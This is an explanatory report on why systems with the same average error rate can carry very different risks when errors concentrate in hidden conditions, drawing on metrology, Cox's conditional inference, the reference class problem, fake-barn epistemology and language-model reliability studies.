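# Why errors that depend on hidden conditions are dangerous even when average accuracy is high

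## What does an average error rate leave out?

The average error rate is the usual summary of how far people can trust an instrument, a medical test, a computer program or a human adviser. It is the number of wrong results divided by the number of cases tested, and it is often the only figure about errors that a buyer or user sees.

Two systems can have the same average error rate and carry very different risks, because one may err equally often wherever people use it while the other is nearly faultless in most circumstances and errs very often in a few. Users of the second system may have no way of telling when they are in one of those few. Reliability engineers, metrologists (who study measurement) and researchers who test artificial intelligence have all met this problem, and each field has its own terms for it. This report uses "condition" to mean any feature of the case, the user or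 the surroundings that may affect the chance of error, such as a patient's age or the temperature of a workshop.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide all the uses of a system into conditions that do not overlap. Each condition has a frequency, w, which is the share of uses that fall in it. Each also has a conditional error rate, e, which is the share of errors among the uses in that condition alone. Then

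average error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

and the frequencies add up to 1. The list of frequencies is the mix of conditions; reliability engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability of safety software as a sum of this form, taken over every demand that may reach the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, do the same for the text-generating programs behind chatbots: they add up a model's success rates in separate domains, such as law and coding, and weight each by its importance in use.

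Now take two imaginary systems. System A errs in 1% of uses in every condition. System B never errs in 98% of uses and errs half the time in the other 2%. Let every error do the same harm, so that severity plays no part. For System A the sum is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01. For System B it is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Over 10,000 uses, the expected errors fall like this:

| Condition | Uses | Errors, System A | Errors, System B |
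|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9,800 | 98 | 0 |
| Rare | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

System A has uniform error, meaning that its error rate is the same in every condition anyone could distinguish. System B has condition-dependent error. The average includes only the information in the bottom row, which is identical for both systems.

An average error rate of 1% limits how high the error rate can be in any single condition. Each condition adds its share of uses, w, times its error rate, e, to the average. None of these products is negative, so none can exceed the average, and e can be at most the average divided by w. The error rate can't exceed 2% in a condition that covers half of all uses, or 10% in one that covers a tenth. If a condition covers 1% of uses or fewer, the system can fail there every time and still average 1%.

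Weighting errors by frequency is right for some purposes, such as when a manufacturer is choosing which software faults to repair. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, cited by Zhao, Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, roughly once in 5,000 years. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, so the manufacturer should start with the five-year fault. But that ranking would not help a customer whose own work happened to trigger a "5,000-year" fault every morning.

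### Accuracy and reliability under stated conditions

If every e in the sum is the same, the average equals e regardless of how often each condition occurs. System A's 1% therefore applies to every user. System B's 1% holds only for a user who meets the rare condition in 2% of uses. For a user who meets it in 10% of uses, System B errs 5% of the time. A user who never meets it sees no errors, and one who always works in it gets a wrong result half the time. An accuracy figure with no stated conditions is therefore complete only if the error rate is the same in every condition, and the figure alone doesn't show whether it is.

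Zhao makes the same point about two people who run the same program. One often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does, so their chances of failure differ. His example from language models is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resembled the easier set nine times in ten, and the harder set otherwise, would see an error rate of about 13%. Someone with the reverse mix would see about 41%. These mixes are hypothetical, but the two scores are real, and a single average across both sets would not describe either person's error rate.

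Engineers include this dependence in their definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, says these conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. The time can also be expressed as a distance run or a number of operating cycles. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt the definition to language models as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks, drawn from a given operational profile, without a failure. The ordinary error rate covers only the case of a single task.

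Similarly, a measuring instrument's performance depends on the conditions in which it is used. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, uses "rated operating condition" for a condition that must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. A "reference operating condition" is one prescribed for testing the instrument, according to JCGM's *reference operating condition*. The two can differ, so a thermometer that is very accurate at its reference condition may be less accurate near the edge of its rated range.

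The habit is newer in AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that developers always pair accuracy measurements with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and it allows for separate results for different segments of the data. In practice, most developers report one score per benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that such a score describes only the questions in the set. The score also reflects whatever mix of conditions the benchmark's makers happened to assemble, which may be quite different from the mix in use.

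### What the user knows about the condition

Nobody can state a condition without knowing of it, and the risk from System B turns mostly on how much its user knows.

Metrologists call something an "influence quantity" if it changes the reading without changing the thing being measured. JCGM's *influence quantity* gives as examples the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod and the amount of bilirubin (the yellow pigment behind jaundice) in a direct measurement of haemoglobin in blood plasma. Suppose System B is a blood test of this kind that is always right for 98% of patients but no better than a coin toss for the 2% who have a lot of bilirubin (these numbers are invented).

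If the laboratory knows about bilirubin and measures it in every sample, it can send the affected 2% to a different test and use System B for everyone else, for whom it makes no errors. System B is then the better product, because System A's errors don't depend on any condition the laboratory could sort patients by, so sorting can't lower its 1% error rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. They point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same kinds of task and the other fails at random, and they prefer predictable failures even to rarer unpredictable ones. Dependence on a condition is therefore a defect only when the condition is hidden.

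Suppose next that the laboratory knows bilirubin matters but has no measurement of it. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001) requires knowing whether the influence quantities lie within the specified range before assigning a result to a measurement. The laboratory knows only that one result in fifty is no better than a coin toss, not which one. It can still reduce the risk. It might confirm every important result by another method, or refuse to start an irreversible treatment on the basis of one test, but 98 of every 100 patients would go through the extra step unnecessarily. It is often better to start measuring bilirubin, so that the laboratory can avoid the condition.

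Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its output before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable when it works alone.

The remaining possibility is that nobody has thought of bilirubin. The laboratory sees that 1% of its results are wrong and has no reason to doubt that it owns System A. It cannot avoid a condition it doesn't know about or take precautions specific to it. General precautions such as a second test may still catch some of the errors, unless the same condition also causes errors in the second test.

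Such conditions can look trivial once someone finds them. In a 2024 study that Zhao describes, Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts given to LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available language model, while keeping their meaning the same. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a question. Accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points across formats. A user who chose a format arbitrarily would have been choosing an error rate without knowing it. As Zhao notes, the study does not show how often real users use the bad formats, so w in the formula remains unknown even where e has been measured.

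A hidden condition affects the error rate, but the user either does not observe it or relies on a model of the system that leaves it out. The term covers both bilirubin that the laboratory fails to measure and bilirubin that nobody suspects. A condition can also be known to the manufacturer but hidden from every customer. Disclosure can fix that, and European law will soon require some of it. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must give the expected level of accuracy, "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. The duty begins in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Disclosure can tell customers what the manufacturer knows, but it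 cannot warn them about a condition that the manufacturer has not foreseen.

### Bias, scatter and calibration

Three more familiar faults are easy to confuse with condition-dependent error, and a bathroom scale is enough to illustrate two of them.

A scale that always reads 1 kg too heavy has a bias, which its owner can correct by subtracting a kilogram from each reading. A scale whose readings vary by a few hundred grams above and below the true weight has random scatter, which its owner can reduce by averaging ten readings. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as error that varies unpredictably. It also states that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error.

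A scale might be exact on tiles but read 5 kg light on thick carpet. A fixed correction would make it wrong on tiles, and averaging ten readings taken on the carpet would give a steady figure that is still 5 kg too low. Metrologists call the difference between the two readings a *variation due to an influence quantity*, which JCGM defines as the change in the indication when the influence quantity (here, the floor surface) changes value while the measured quantity stays the same. This fault is hard to diagnose because it looks like a constant bias to someone who always uses the scale on carpet, if they notice it at all, and like random error to someone who moves the scale from room to room without paying attention to the floor.

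In forecasting, calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of 80% confidence, which should go with success 80% of the time. A weather service is badly calibrated if it rains on only half the days when it announces an 80% chance of rain. A system can be badly calibrated even if its errors don't depend on conditions. If System A displayed "90% sure" beside every result, it would be underconfident by the same amount everywhere.

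Average calibration can also hide errors that are concentrated in one group of patients. If System B displays "99% sure" beside every blood test and 99% of the results are right, it is perfectly calibrated by the usual check. But for patients with jaundice, only about half of the results labeled "99% sure" are right.

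## Which error rate applies to the case in hand?

*Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*, by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, describes someone who reports their weight from one of two scales. Half the time they use a scale that is always right, and half the time one that is right with probability 0.5. Over many reports, the proportion that are correct will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Mayo allows that we might call this person right with probability ¾, but only until we learn which scale gave the reading. If it was the bad scale, the overall error rate is "scarcely relevant" to how much to trust that reading.

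A patient with jaundice who takes System B's blood test is in a similar position. The 1% average error rate is correct, but the 50% rate among patients with jaundice applies to this patient's result. A standard method of designing statistical tests can nevertheless lead to using the average rate, as the statistician David Cox showed with the example on which Mayo's scales are based.

### Cox's two instruments

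Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagines a random device that picks one of two data sources with equal probability. The investigator sees which one it picked. Both sources give readings scattered around the same unknown value, but the readings from one are scattered far more widely.

Suppose a chemist has two laboratory balances. Readings have a standard deviation of 10 mg on the coarse balance and 0.1 mg on the fine one (the figures are invented). The chemist tosses a coin to choose a balance, weighs a filter once, and must decide whether it carries no residue or about 10 mg. The chemist will accept false reports of residue, or false alarms, on 5% of clean filters.

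The obvious rule is to report residue when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of whichever balance the coin picked, since scatter alone produces a reading that high about 5% of the time. Cox calls this the conditional test. It is not the most powerful test, meaning the one that detects real residue most often for the same overall rate of false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem for finding such tests, gives a cut-off of about 1.28 standard deviations for the coarse balance and about 5 for the fine one. For these balances the two rules compare as follows:

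| Rule | Balance | Cut-off | False alarms | Residue detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Coarse | 16.4 mg | 5% | 26% |
| Conditional | Fine | 0.164 mg | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Conditional | Average | | 5% | 63% |
| Most powerful | Coarse | 12.8 mg | 10% | 39% |
| Most powerful | Fine | 0.5 mg | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |
| Most powerful | Average | | 5% | 69% |

Ten milligrams is a hundred standard deviations on the fine balance, so almost any cut-off between zero and 10 mg will separate a clean filter from a dirty one. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 mg removes nearly all of that balance's false alarms without reducing detection. The coarse balance can then have a false-alarm rate of 10% while the average stays at 5%, and its lower cut-off catches more residue. A designer who optimises the average this way deliberately replaces a uniform false-alarm rate with a condition-dependent one.

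Suppose the coin picks the coarse balance and the reading is 14 mg. That is too low to report residue under the conditional rule but high enough under the most powerful rule, only because the coin might have sent the filter to a better instrument. Cox thinks that possibility is irrelevant to interpreting a reading from the coarse balance. He writes that the unconditional test "is surely no good" for someone who wants to know "what we can learn from the data that we have".

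### What a long-run rule is for

Cox concedes that the unconditional test suits someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, though he doubts that those particular properties are sensible to want here. Many people do want such a rule. A factory that weighs thousands of its own filters, and itself bears the consequences of every false alarm and every missed residue, does better with the most powerful test because it catches more contamination for the same number of false alarms.

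Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, judged statistical methods by this kind of performance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Neyman (1977) recalled with amusement that when an authority called confidence intervals discredited, a practising statistician replied that they met "certain needs of applied work".

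The factory's reasoning doesn't carry over so easily if each filter belongs to a different customer. Customers whose clean filters go to the coarse balance face a 10% chance of a false report, while those whose clean filters go to the fine balance face almost none. The overall rate is still 5%, but after the coin flip no customer has a 5% risk.

A long-run guarantee can hold even for a method that ignores the data. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* repeats an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 1, and someone draws a random number unrelated to it. On 90% of draws they report "between 0 and 1", on 5% "below one half", and on 5% "one half or more". Exactly one of the two half-range reports is correct whatever the true value is, so the method is right 95% of the time but provides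 no information about the quantity. For any given value, the 95% is an average over two reports that are always right and one that is always wrong, and nobody can tell which of the half-range reports is the wrong one.

### Ancillary statistics

Cox proposes calculating the error rate over imagined repetitions that resemble the actual observation as closely as possible, in every respect that does not help to identify the unknown value. He takes the idea from Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who introduced the term "ancillary statistic" for a feature of the data whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown value. The coin toss is an ancillary statistic. The chemist can use its result to judge how precise the reading is, but not whether the filter is dirty. Conditioning on the toss means counting errors only among weighings on the same balance.

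Researchers who fit a line to data routinely calculate the uncertainty for the sample they have, not for other samples they might have drawn. In a study of how blood pressure rises with age in a random sample of people, they use the ages of the people actually sampled. If everyone in the sample happened to be about 40, the slope would be very uncertain, even if the average sample would be informative. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, regard fitting a line as the most important application of this approach. They argue that if statisticians judge a method by how it would perform in hypothetical repetitions, those repetitions must match the data in hand.

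Cox's coin toss is the easy case. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026) distinguishes a weak conditionality principle, which covers a random choice between experiments, from a strong one, which covers any ancillary statistic within a single experiment. The strong principle can give odd results, as in one of Cox's examples. Let x be a single number between −½ and ½, with probability density 1 + 2θx. The unknown θ lies between −1 and 1 and tilts the distribution towards positive or negative values. The absolute value of x has the same distribution for every θ, so it is ancillary. Conditioning on it leaves only the sign to test with, and both signs are equally likely if θ is 0, so the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if θ is 0) can never fall below ½. Without conditioning, x = 0.49 would have a p-value of 0.01.

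Cox calls his result curious but reasonable, and the density supports this. At x = 0.49, the density is 1 when θ is 0 and at most 1.98 for any other θ, so no value of θ makes the observation even twice as likely as θ = 0 does. The observation is therefore weak evidence against θ = 0, weaker than the p-value of 0.01 suggests.

Statisticians disagree about how far to take the principle. Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, knew of "no sound counter-examples" to conditioning, but Basu had published an example in 1964 in which the ancillary argument led to what he called a "totally unacceptable" reference set (quoted by Casella). Some models also have more than one ancillary statistic, and Reid and Cox say that statisticians then choose among them by somewhat ad hoc criteria. Conditioning can also reduce efficiency in small samples, according to *Conditionality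 principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024), although the loss tends to disappear as samples grow. These disputes are about which features other than the coin toss to condition on, and they don't justify applying the 75% figure to a reading from a scale known to be bad.

Many conditions that matter in practice are not ancillary. In the blood test, bilirubin would be ancillary only if patients with jaundice had the same range of haemoglobin levels as everyone else. If their levels tend to be lower, a high bilirubin reading is evidence about both the patient's haemoglobin level and the test's reliability, and a laboratory should use it for both purposes.

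### Recognisable and relevant subsets

Fisher proposed a more general requirement in 1956. *Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) explains that he came to think a statement of probability has three elements: a reference set of cases, the claim that the present case belongs to it, and the claim that it has no "recognisable" subset. A subset is recognisable if people can identify it and the probability within it is different. System A's 1% meets the requirement because no subgroup of patients has a different error rate. System B's 1% fails once the laboratory can measure bilirubin. The right error rate therefore depends partly on what the person quoting it can observe. A laboratory that cannot detect jaundice could still quote 1% for System B. Whether its patients would have reason to prefer System A for a single test is a separate question.

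Fisher believed that Student's t, one of the most widely used methods in statistics, met his requirement. It gives a confidence interval for a mean from a small sample, and he asserted that no recognisable subset of samples would give intervals with a different chance of containing the true mean. Zabell notes that Fisher had an intuition but no proof. In 1963 Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found such a subset. Casella describes a later generalisation, which shows that t intervals contain the true mean at a higher rate than stated when the sample mean is close to zero compared with the spread of the sample, a condition anyone can check from the data. Since the overall rate is exactly as stated, intervals from the other samples must contain the true mean at a lower rate.

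Buehler suggested a criterion in 1959 for judging how much the shortfall matters. A *negatively biased relevant subset* is a fixed set of possible data within which the intervals contain the true value less often than advertised, by at least some fixed margin, whatever the true value is. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) emphasises that this is a much stronger condition than being recognisable, because a subset that gives poor results only for some true values does not qualify. Robinson (1976) proved that the t intervals have no such subset. He explains in terms of betting that no strategy of betting that the advertised confidence is too high makes money on average for every possible true value.

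Anyone offering such bets on System B's results would lose heavily. At the odds that match a 1% error rate, a £1 bet that a result is wrong wins £99 if it is wrong. A gambler who measures bilirubin and bets only on patients with jaundice wins half the time, for an average gain of £49 a bet. With System A, the average gain is zero whichever patients the gambler selects.

Some real methods also have such subsets. Fisher criticised a test that Bernard Welch devised for comparing the means of two groups whose variances may differ. Casella reports that when the two samples have equal variances, Welch's test rejects a true hypothesis of equal means more often than its stated error rate. A researcher who sees equal variances in the data could therefore know that the stated rate is too low.

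Casella warns, however, that the criticism may be empty if nobody would sensibly reason from the subset. Any large body of data contains subsets with unusual error rates, if only by chance. Fisher was good at identifying the subsets that mattered, but neither he nor Basu left a general method for finding them. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), there is still no universally accepted principle for deciding what to condition on.

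### The reference class problem

Philosophers discussed this problem long before Cox. The logician John Venn wrote about it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave it its usual name, the reference class problem, in the twentieth century. A reference class is the group of cases used to calculate a rate. Every case belongs to many such groups, and their rates can differ.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, take an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred, a Canadian former scout, was at the rodeo. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on everyone there, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. There is no rate for Canadian scouts because Alfred is the only one.

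Taken literally, these totals show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians add up to eleven, but only ten people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must have been counted twice. If twelve people had paid, the totals would not show whether Alfred was one of them. In general, the rates for two overlapping groups do not usually determine the rate for people who belong to both. If a blood test errs for 0.5% of women and 3% of diabetics, its error rate for diabetic women could be below both figures, between them or above them.

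Sometimes one reference class is plainly better than another. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she had apparently relied on the proportion of black people at the club who were attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she had ignored a visible feature that separated attendants from members.

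Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But classes lose data quickly as they narrow, and a class of patients who match the present one in every respect is empty. Suppose a laboratory has checked 10,000 results and sorts its patients by ten yes-or-no features, such as sex, diabetes and jaundice. That makes 1,024 classes, with about ten results in each. Even if all ten results in a class are correct, the true error rate there could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% limit.

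Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, call this a trade-off between relevance and robustness. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for Mr Payne, who is 50, weighs 200 pounds and exercises once a month. The average over everyone in a clinical trial includes a 12-year-old girl, whose outcome is no guide to his, but the trial may contain nobody who matches him exactly. The doctor has to choose a comparison group somewhere in between, and Liu and Meng say there is no consensus on where. They place ordinary long-run statistics, which does no matching, at one extreme and Bayesian statistics, which updates prior probabilities on all the data, at the other.

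Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, set a stricter standard, under which no further division of a proper reference class would change the probability. System A's patients form such a class by definition. Roth and Tolbert point out that in real life nobody can confirm that a class meets this standard, because it applies to every possible division and data are finite. A laboratory that finds no difference after sorting its patients in fifty ways may not have tried sorting them by bilirubin.

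Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects any account of probability meant to guide people in single cases, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He concluded that conditional probabilities are fundamental. On that view, "1% among all patients" and "50% among patients with jaundice" are complete statements, while "the error rate for this patient" still needs a class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related argument about medicine, in response to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat a probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this does not resolve the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should go into the belief.

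Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about people who make many predictions. Suppose two models estimate each hospital patient's chance of readmission, and they often disagree by more than 5 percentage points. The hospital can group together all the patients for whom the first model's estimate is more than 5 points higher. The models' average predictions for this group also differ by more than 5 points, so at least one average must be more than 2.5 points away from the group's actual readmission rate. The hospital can find out which model is wrong, correct it for that group and repeat the comparison. Each correction improves accuracy, so the process must end. In one of their illustrations, about 34,000 records are enough to make two models agree to within 5 points for 95% of patients.

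That leaves 5% of patients for whom the models may still disagree by any amount. System B's rare condition covers only 2% of patients, so all of them could be in that 5%. Reducing the tolerance to 1% would take about 9.5 million records by the same formula. Two models may also agree because both leave out the same hidden condition. Roth and Tolbert say that their method does not solve the problem for a single individual. Whether any method can guarantee a low error rate in every condition is an even harder question.

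### Reliable eyesight among fake barns

In the theory of knowledge, whether a belief is justified depends on the choice of reference class. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This theory, called reliabilism, explains why people may trust their eyesight and should not trust wishful thinking. But reliability is a property of types of process, and the process that produces any given belief belongs to many types at once.

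Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed this objection, the generality problem, in a 1998 paper. In their example, a woman named Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced her belief belongs to many types: using her eyes, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and forming a belief about a maple on a sunny afternoon. These types may have quite different error rates. A type can also be so narrow that it has only one instance, in which case its reliability is 100% if she is right and zero if she is wrong. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way of choosing a type, and that without one the theory does not determine which beliefs are justified.

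Goldman had already published a case in 1976, which he credited to Carl Ginet, where the choice matters a great deal. Henry is driving through the countryside, pointing things out to his son. He sees a barn in clear view and correctly says that it is a barn. But without knowing it, he has driven into a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he just happened to look at a real one. Goldman concludes, as many philosophers do, that Henry does not know it is a barn, because he could not have told it from the fakes around it.

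Henry's eyesight behaves like System B. Over a lifetime of driving, he is almost never wrong about barns. But if this county has 19 facades for every real barn, 95% of his barn reports here will be wrong, and nothing he can see from the road would warn him. His case also suggests that the two rates may be relevant to different questions. Many philosophers would say that Henry's belief is justified, because he has good eyesight and good light, but that he lacks knowledge because of where he is.

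Reliabilists have several replies to the generality problem. Mark Heller argued in 1995 that the context of a conversation usually settles which type the speakers have in mind, much as a doctor treating a patient with jaundice would ask about errors among patients with jaundice. That works only if the speakers know about the condition. James Beebe suggested in 2004 that, among beliefs formed by the same mental procedure, the right class is the broadest one that no statistically relevant factor divides. This is close to Salmon's standard. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that dividing classes this way leaves only classes in which the process is always right or always wrong.

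Juan Comesaña replied in 2006 that every theory of justification must explain what it is for a belief to rest on certain evidence, and that the evidence then identifies the type. This seems about right for Smith. It helps less with Henry, whose evidence looks the same inside the county and outside it, so someone would still have to decide which roads to include when counting his mistakes.

Other philosophers doubt Goldman's verdict itself. In 2005, Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne showed that intuitions about Henry shift with details such as how near the fakes are and whether he was likely to look at one, and they found no stable principle behind the shifts. Ernest Sosa holds that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge because he is right through his skill at recognising barns, just as an archer's shot can succeed through skill even if a gust of wind might easily have spoiled it. In a 2014 survey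 by David Colaço and colleagues, members of the public said that people in fake-barn cases had knowledge, although less readily than in ordinary cases, and adding more fakes did not make them less willing to say so.

These doubts weaken the case as evidence about the meaning of "know", but they do not change how often Henry will be wrong. A surveyor who relied on his next hundred barn reports from that county would map about 95 barns that do not exist, whether or not Henry knew that the first barn he pointed to was real.

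## If the condition cannot be seen, is the error any worse than chance?

Henry's next hundred barn reports go wrong together because they all come from one county. Someone who needs only one report and does not know which county it will come from is in a different position, as is a patient who will take a single blood test and cannot find out about their bilirubin. There is a good argument that this patient has no reason to prefer System A to System B.

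### One test from a known mix

The argument has four premises:

- The patient takes one test, and only that result matters.
- The patient comes from the usual mix, in which 2% of people have high bilirubin.
- Neither the patient nor anyone advising them has any clue to whether they are among the 2%.
- A wrong result does the same harm whether or not bilirubin is high.

A patient who knows only the mix of patients should put their chance of high bilirubin at 2%, and so the chance of an error at 1% with either system. If a wrong result costs £1,000, the expected loss is £10 with either system.

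A dislike of risk makes no difference, because both gambles carry a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing £1,000. Cautious people may turn down a gamble when its outcomes are more spread out than another's, but here the spread is the same.

The patient's real risk from System B is either zero or 50%, but the patient doesn't know which, and weighting the two possibilities by their frequencies gives 1% again. Earthquake analysts have had a similar argument. They often separate the randomness of earthquakes from their own ignorance about them, but a review by the US National Academies questioned how much the people who use their results need that separation to make decisions.

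### Hidden causes behind a coin toss

One could go further and argue that System A's errors are no different in kind. Each may also have a cause, such as an air bubble in the sample. An observer who could measure every such cause would know in advance which results would be wrong. For that observer, System A's error rate would be 100% in some conditions and zero in the rest, and its errors would seem uniform only to people who didn't know the causes.

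Even a coin toss depends on hidden conditions, because the coin's starting state and Newton's laws determine how it lands. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted from a physical model that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time, because people make it wobble. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, with 48 people and 350,757 tosses. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, while heads came up 50.0% of the time. The same-side rate ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across people and tended to fall with practice. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, though the team thinks this unlikely.

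A coin toss is a very mild example of System B. The chance of heads depends on which side starts facing up, and the two rates average to one half. People who can't see the starting side are still fully justified in calling the toss fair.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained in *Calcul des probabilités* (1912) why such ignorance can support a definite probability. He imagined a wheel with many equal divisions, alternately red and black. Someone spins it, and the division that stops opposite a fixed pointer gives the result. Nobody knows how hard the person will spin, yet the chance of red is always very close to ½.

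His proof needs only one assumption. Let f(θ) be the probability density of the total angle θ through which the wheel turns, up to some largest angle T. Assume that the slope of f is never steeper than M, so the density has no sudden jumps. Let each division be ε wide, and compare a red division with the black one beside it. Over their combined width of 2ε, f can change by at most 2Mε, so the areas under the curve above them differ by at most 2Mε². There are T/2ε such pairs. The total red and black areas therefore differ by at most

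T/2ε × 2Mε² = MTε

which shrinks to nothing as the divisions get narrower. Suppose the wheel makes at most ten turns, with five the most likely and the density falling in a straight line on either side. With 100 divisions, the chance of red must lie between 49.8% and 50.2%. With only two divisions, the same bound allows anything from 40% to 60%.

This reasoning became known as the method of arbitrary functions, and Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s, according to Blackwell's synopsis of a book on the subject. It also distinguishes System A from System B, even though the errors in both have causes. Suppose black now stands for an error. On System A's wheel, thousands of thin black slivers are spread evenly round the rim and cover 1% of it. On System B's wheel, all the slivers lie in one sector that covers 2% of the rim, and half of that sector is black. A hard spin lands on black about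 1% of the time on either wheel. But if the bearings wear and the wheel starts to stop more often in one part of the rim, System A's wheel still lands on black 1% of the time, while System B's does so anywhere between 0% and 50% of the time.

Even good mixing makes outcomes unpredictable only to people who can't measure the causes. Live Science's *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette* reports that Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse found ways to beat the casino's usual advantage. A player needs to know the ball's position and the relative speeds of the ball and wheel when the croupier releases the ball.

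A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, but engineers still need probability to describe its failures, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. Their example is a program that protects a nuclear reactor. Each demand on the program is a sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and the demands it would handle wrongly make up its "failure set". This set is fixed, but nobody can predict which demand will come next, so the chance of failure on the next demand is the total probability of all the demands in the set. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that such failures are as random as those of worn-out hardware.

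Engineers often call uncertainty "epistemic" (ignorance) if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and "aleatory" (chance) if not (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009, *Aleatory or epistemic?*). System B's errors are epistemic for anyone who could measure bilirubin. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, emphasise that the two kinds also mix. Wind is random, but they point out that a designer knows its long-term behaviour only through limited records.

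Every error may have a hidden cause, as in the objection from determinism, but some hidden causes are more dangerous than others. System B is worse than chance when one of the premises about the single test fails. If the condition persists from one use to the next, errors come in clusters, and if the mix shifts, average accuracy shifts too. Even a single use can be more dangerous if the condition coincides with high stakes or if someone can choose it.

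### Errors that fall where they cost most

For each condition, let L be the average loss that an error there would cause. The expected loss per use is the sum of w × e × L over all conditions. Write ē for the average error rate and L̄ for the average of L, both weighted by how often each condition occurs. The covariance of error rate and loss is the weighted average of (e − ē)(L − L̄), and it is positive when errors are most frequent where they do the most harm. Multiplying out the brackets gives the weighted average of eL, minus ēL̄. Hence

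expected loss per use = ēL̄ + covariance of e and L

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 in System B's bad condition and 1 everywhere else. Then L̄ is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate × average loss | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.9702 |
| Expected loss per use | 0.0298 | 1 |

The expected loss from System B is about 34 times that from System A, even for a single use by someone who can't see the condition. The covariance between System A's error rate and the stakes is zero however the stakes vary, because its error rate is constant.

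Covariance can also make System B the better choice. If an error causes a loss of 1 in the bad condition and 100 elsewhere, the expected loss per use is 0.98 for System A and only 0.01 for System B. In the original example, a buyer who knows only that a system averages 1% errors and that the high-loss condition covers 2% of uses could face an expected loss anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per use, depending on where the errors fall. System B is at the top of that range because all of its errors fall in the high-loss condition.

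There is some reason to expect the unfavourable case in safety equipment. Littlewood and colleagues describe safety systems as operating only when something else is already in a potentially dangerous state. A pressure sensor that fails only when a boiler overheats could have excellent average accuracy over a year of normal running.

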